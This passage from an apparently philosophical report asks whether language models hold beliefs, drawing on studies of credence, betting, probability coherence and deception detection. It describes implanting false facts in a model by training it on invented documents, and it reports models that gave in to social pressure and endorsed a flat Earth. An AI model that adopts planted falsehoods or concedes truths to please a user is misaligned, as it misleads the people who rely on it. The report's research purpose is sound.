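| 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | 19 times as bad |

Each row describes the same decision for someone who maximises expected points. A bet that wins r points with probability p and otherwise loses 1 is worth taking if pr > 1 − p, that is, if p > 1/(r + 1).

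Smolin and Wilder could not allow just any relation between the hidden credence and the answers. A single number can encode anything if we may decode it however we like. For instance, the digits of 0.1011001110100101 could list sixteen yes-or-no answers. They therefore required that a higher credence always make a model more likely to act, according to a simple formula:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β log(z / (1 − z))

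Here z is the hidden credence and P is the probability that the model chooses to act, for example by screening the patient. The numbers α and β are estimated separately for each prompt, with β above 0. Together they determine a threshold, the credence at which the model is equally likely to act or not. The larger β is, the more sharply the model's choices change around the threshold. If the threshold is 0.2 and β is 2, the model acts 17 per cent of the time at a credence of 0.1 and 75 per cent of the time at 0.3. With the same threshold and a β of 10, it acts less than 0.1 per cent of the time at 0.1 and more than 99 per cent of the time at 0.3.

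They estimated these numbers from most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. In each test case, they inferred the credence from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then did the reverse, predicting the three answers from the decisions. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often they put two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5.

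For the most capable models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much less predictable. Their decisions still tended to change with the inferred credence, but weakly and with a lot of noise. The most capable models came closer to following a rule of acting whenever the credence passed a threshold.

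Smolin and Wilder also estimated the formula from two of the three framings and tested it on the third, and did the same with the three subjects. Predictions for the strongest models stayed accurate even when both the framing and the subject were new, but those for weaker models became much worse. Allowing a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions for any model. It would have helped if, for example, a model had a general tendency to say yes that varied from case to case independently of its credence.

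### When the wording changes the decision

A model may give an event a probability of 60 per cent and then turn down a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. At that probability, accepting would gain it 0.8 points on average. Its decisions might still depend on a credence in a regular way, but with the wrong threshold for accepting bets, so the refusal alone doesn't show that it has no real credence in the event.

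Smolin and Wilder found that the less capable models used different credence thresholds for action under framings that should have been equivalent. These models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to follow a rule about probabilities, which could reflect caution about risk and so need not be a mistake. The strongest models showed few of these differences and mostly acted near the threshold in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models can usefully be said to have degrees of belief, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities.

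This seems right, though limited. People who are unsure how to turn "fairly likely" into a number still have degrees of confidence, and an unexpected threshold does not show that someone has no credence.

### What the predictions establish

The predictions are evidence of a modest kind of action guidance, because the same credence predicts behaviour under different payoffs and so combines with something like a goal. Smolin and Wilder write that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs, and that models may form beliefs and respond to evidence by quite different means from people. They also studied only isolated decisions about a question with two possible answers.

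One reason for caution is that every prompt told the model to write out its reasoning before answering. When a prompt says to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent, the obvious approach is to estimate the probability and compare it with 20 per cent. So some of the agreement between answers may show only that a model makes nearly the same estimate each time it reads the same case. A hospital's risk calculator makes exactly the same estimate each time, so its concordance would be close to 1, but few people would say that it believes the patient is ill.

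The models can do much more than the calculator. The calculator, like the thermostat, follows one simple rule, but nobody knows a comparably simple rule that covers the models' behaviour on kidney disease, the game Werewolf and survey experiments. Bennett thought we may explain behaviour by beliefs in cases like this.

There may also be no single state in the model that corresponds to the inferred credence. If old age made a model more likely to say yes to each of the sixteen prompts through a separate process, the answers would still be correlated. The success with new framings makes separate processes less likely, since they would have to produce consistent answers without having been fitted together, but it doesn't rule them out. This need not trouble an interpretationist, but a representationalist would want to find the state and change it.

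The predictions concern what a model will answer, and they also don't directly test whether those answers are true. A model that was consistently wrong about kidneys could have a concordance of 0.95.

### Stated confidence and decisions

Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. On this evidence, a good way to measure a model's credence would be to ask it how likely something is. Other studies have found a larger gap between what models state and what they do.

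In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang, Wilder and colleagues (2026) asked four models about patients in four medical tasks, concerning heart disease, diabetes, and fever or crying in children. For each patient, they asked in one conversation for the probability that the patient had a condition. In another, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

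If the stated probability sums up all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, then once we know that probability, the model's decision to diagnose should not help us predict who is ill. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.3 for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them turn out to be ill, which matches the stated probability. If the model diagnosed 40 of the 100, and 20 of those were ill compared with 10 of the other 60, then the patients it diagnosed were three times as likely to be ill. Its decisions therefore used information that its stated probability left out.

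In all sixteen combinations of model and task, the decisions contained some extra information of this kind, though usually not much. For Llama-4 Scout, the weakest performer, knowing the decision reduced the average squared error in predicting the illness by about 15 per cent. For DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5, the reduction averaged 5 or 6 per cent, and for two of these three it was not clearly different from zero.

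Yamin and colleagues also tested whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Decisions clearly did so in nine of the sixteen combinations, and only one combination clearly violated even a weaker version of the requirement. The researchers assume nothing about the model's values except that they depend on the action and the patient's condition. This avoids a difficulty with Ramsey's method, which requires us to find prizes that the subject wants.

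Passing these tests would not prove that a model believes what it says. A system that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the first, and a skilled enough liar could pass both. Yamin and colleagues compare a pass to a failed attempt to refute the model's report.

Their results are easier to reconcile with those of Smolin and Wilder than they first appear, because a single stated number is a noisy measurement of a model's credence. If a model's credence is 0.3 but it sometimes writes 0.25 and sometimes 0.35, its decision will contain a little information that the stated number lacks, even if the same credence produced both the number and the decision. When Smolin and Wilder instead inferred a credence from all sixteen answers, the decisions of capable models generally contained little extra information. The two studies used different models and tasks, so noise may not fully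 explain the difference in their results.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, concluded that the confidence models state in answer to isolated questions does not align with what they do in interactive settings, including whether they bet in the direction of their stated beliefs. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise warns that a model's stated uncertainty may not match its actions, and notes that researchers have rarely tested whether models use their confidence to choose between actions when the payoffs change.

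If a model often bets against events it has rated as likely, its stated probabilities are not guiding its bets. Refusing to bet is weaker evidence of this. Someone who thinks an event is likely may turn down a bet on it because she dislikes gambling, but that dislike would not lead her to bet against it.

Some evidence from betting is positive. In a pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether six other models would answer 100 questions in mathematics and logic correctly, and staked an invented currency on their predictions. Predictions with stakes of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99 per cent of the time, and those with stakes below 1,000 about 74 per cent. Larger bets were thus more likely to be right, even though the models could not spend the coins. A model may therefore show a sensible degree of confidence in one betting task and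 not in another.

### The rules of probability

A person's credences should obey the rules of probability. For example, a doctor might think there is a 40 per cent chance that a patient smokes, and put his chance of being ill at 50 per cent if he does and 10 per cent if he doesn't. Her overall credence that he is ill should be the average of those last two figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, which is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.26.

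Yamin and colleagues tested models on calculations like this one and found substantial errors. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on these calculations. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2026 paper, *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, which Smolin and Wilder cite as evidence that models' stated probabilities break the rules of probability.

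In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models questioned in separate conversations often gave probabilities for a set of alternatives that did not add up to 1, and often gave different probabilities for equivalent descriptions of an event. Within a single conversation, stronger models were mostly coherent, perhaps partly because they could use their earlier answers to make the next one fit. Without a chance to reason first, models also failed to change their probabilities by the right amount when given new evidence.

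Errors like these are a reason not to treat a stated probability as exact. They are weaker evidence that a model has no credences, because people also break the rules of probability, and a credence can affect a decision even when it conflicts with other credences. But the rules also matter for truth tracking. A system that changes its credence in the right direction but by the wrong amount still responds to evidence, while one whose credences changed at random would not.

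### Implanting a false fact

Even when one of a model's answers predicts another, it is unclear whether a shared belief produced both. We can test this by changing what the model takes to be true and seeing what else changes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a golfer having turned down an offer in 2022, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance rather than the square.

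They compared three ways of implanting a fact: asserting it in a persuasive text at the start of the conversation, editing the parts of the network associated with it, and training the model further on about 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world in which the fact was true.

One false fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, rather than 350. To see whether the model would use this, Slocum and colleagues asked it, without mentioning the false fact, to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one.

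Models trained on the documents generally used the implanted facts in all three kinds of request. Some effects were quite remote. For example, the false law of gravity affected an estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Models that received the false fact at the start of the conversation also used it widely. Editing the network mostly failed, often because it changed one consequence of a fact but not others.

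The methods gave different results when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. They told a model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from first principles, or they had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Models that had only read the false fact in the conversation often gave it up. Those that had trained on the documents usually kept it, and many argued back. Probes of the models' activations gave a similar result. Facts implanted by training on documents often looked like known truths, while facts given at the start of the conversation did not.

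This is some of the best evidence that a language model can have a state that works like a belief. One change affected code, advice and calculations, whereas most experiments that alter activations directly affect only true-or-false verdicts. The results also separate belief from something like Bratman's acceptance. A model given the false fact in its instructions takes it for granted in its work, like the woman who budgets for the highest costs, but it gives the fact up easily, and its activations still distinguish it from what the model learned in training.

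This evidence is limited because the training documents described the false world in detail, including some consequences of the fact. A model may therefore have learned several of those consequences separately rather than inferring them from the fact. Slocum and colleagues found that variety among the documents was important for getting a fact to spread, which fits both explanations equally well. Separate learning is a harder way to explain the remote effects, but we would need to know that the documents did not mention them.

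The absurd facts took hold less well. A model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The activations for such facts also differed from those for known truths. We might expect these results if the model's information about gravity was connected with much else it had learned, such as facts about orbits, that would conflict with the new law. This is also a clear case of in-between belief, because neither saying that the model believed the law nor saying that it didn't fits everything it did.

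Resistance to challenge is also a mixed sign, because a belief should survive bad arguments but weaken in response to good evidence. A model that keeps its false view of baking after someone points out a real contradiction may be less sensitive to truth than one that gives way. But the model had been trained on 40,000 documents that supported the false view, and a stranger's arguments in one conversation may not outweigh them. Like the woman beside the film studio, the model had misleading evidence.

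### Giving up basic facts

Models sometimes abandon true statements much more easily than Slocum's models abandoned false ones. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models would stand by five basic facts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4, under sustained pressure from a user. The user appealed to trust and friendship or raised general doubts about whether a language model can know anything, but offered no evidence against the facts.

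Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025. All firmly rejected the false claims at first but eventually either endorsed them or withdrew their support for the truth, typically within three to eight turns. Eight successors available in February 2026 resisted longer. Some no longer gave way to appeals to friendship, but they still gave way to the sceptical arguments. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so in any run, so the results show that a model could give way, but not how often.

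Sokol and colleagues conclude that the facts did not function as core beliefs, which a believer protects even when she can't answer an objection, because so many of her other beliefs depend on them. For example, most people who lose an argument with a sceptic still believe that the Earth is round. But the researchers did not test people in the same conversations, and they note that people sometimes go along with what someone says without changing their minds.

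The models may have done the same. One model from DeepSeek declared that the Earth was flat after the user presented agreement as a matter of personal trust. This reads more like a concession to the user than a change of view about the Earth. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to agree merely hypothetically and excluded openly hypothetical responses, but they accept that a model could still be accommodating the user or pretending without the text showing it.

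In another conversation GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, went on to describe how ships on a flat Earth fade into haze instead of sinking below the horizon. Sokol and colleagues point out that human beliefs typically lead to further conclusions in this way. Stories and pretence typically do too, as when the child in the box warned her brother about the sharks.

Comparing this with the implanted facts shows why resistance alone is a poor measure of belief. By that measure, some models might believe a false baking temperature more firmly than they believe that 2 + 2 = 4. The comparison is rough, since the models and kinds of pressure differed, but that conclusion would still be hard to accept because models rely on simple arithmetic in so much of what they do.

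A better test would be to wait until the model has declared that the Earth is flat, then ask it in the same conversation to work out the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney for a passenger about to book. If it still used a globe, the user would have changed what it said about the Earth but not what guided its calculations. If it used a flat map and got the route wrong, there would be a stronger case that its belief had changed. Sokol and colleagues suggest looking at the model's activations as well, to see whether its representation of the claim changes when it gives in to the user.

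We can also make the opposite mistake, and assume that a model has changed only what it says when it has changed what it believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead have changed its beliefs, as the supposed expert's note may have done in Ying and colleagues' experiment. They add that models readily play roles, so it is often unclear whether a model in a fictional scenario is trying to deceive anyone or following an instruction to write as a deceptive character.

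In most of the conversations that Sokol and colleagues describe, I think the model more likely changed what it said than the state that guides its calculations, since the user gave it social reasons to agree and no evidence. This explanation still leaves a problem for those who attribute beliefs to models. If a model's assertions can so easily differ from that state, we can't rely on them to find out what the state is.

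### Who the believer is

For convenience, this report has so far said that "the model" believes something. But the same trained network can take part in thousands of conversations at once, and may affirm a claim in one while denying it in another. A single believer responsible for all of them would constantly contradict itself.

Smolin and Wilder take three candidates for the believer from recent work by David Chalmers, by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, and by Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. The first is the trained model, whose parameters are the same in every conversation. The second is an instance, the model together with the text of one conversation. The third is something in between, such as the model while it has a particular persona, a character or manner it can adopt in many conversations.

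The researchers tested how much an instance's beliefs depend on its own reasoning. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 a case, such as the patient with possible kidney disease, and had each model write five pieces of reasoning about it. The pieces differed because a program picks tokens partly at random. From each piece, the researchers then sampled five answers about how probable the disease was. With 30 cases in each subject, this produced 750 answers per model and subject.

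If the trained model had a fixed credence about each patient, its answers should not depend on which piece of reasoning they followed. If five answers were all close to 0.2 after one piece of reasoning and another five were all close to 0.6 after a different one, the reasoning would explain nearly all the variation. The actual results were in between, with the shared reasoning typically explaining about half of the variation among answers about the same case.

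Smolin and Wilder then repeated their original test with a larger set of reasoning samples, inferring a credence from some answers and using it to predict the others. Their predictions were usually somewhat successful when the two groups of answers followed different pieces of reasoning about the same case. But they were generally better, and sometimes much better, when all the answers followed the same reasoning.

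This supports attributing some beliefs to instances. Before the model reasons about the patient, it may have no settled view of whether he is ill, only information about kidneys and a tendency to reach certain conclusions. Two instances can then reach different conclusions, as two doctors with the same training might. But even after reasoning, an instance's view isn't completely settled, since much of the variation remained among answers that shared the same reasoning.

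It is more natural to attribute general knowledge to the trained model. The model can use the fact that Paris is in France in nearly every conversation without having to work it out. The same applies to the false baking temperature in Slocum's experiment, because the further training changed the parameters and so affected every later conversation. But if one of Sokol's models did come to believe that the Earth was flat, only that instance believed it, and the belief would not carry over to the next conversation.

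Smolin and Wilder did not test personas, though they suggest that their method could compare the candidates. We could have one model write as several characters and test whether a credence inferred from one conversation predicts answers in another better when the character is the same. A positive result would not be enough to show that the character believed anything. A novelist can write a flat-earther with consistent opinions, and we could use those opinions to predict what he would say about eclipses, but we would need the novelist's own beliefs to predict what she does when she books a flight.

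We can tell a novelist's beliefs from her character's because she does things other than write the character. A model told to write as a flat-earther may do everything in character until the conversation ends. If we asked it to plan a real flight and it used a globe, it would be behaving like the novelist. If it used the flat map, we would still have to check whether other information in the network distinguished the claim that the Earth is flat from known truths, as happened when Slocum and colleagues put a false fact in the instructions. If so, it would be reasonable to say that the instance was taking the claim for granted, while the trained model retained the information that the Earth is round and would use it in the next conversation.
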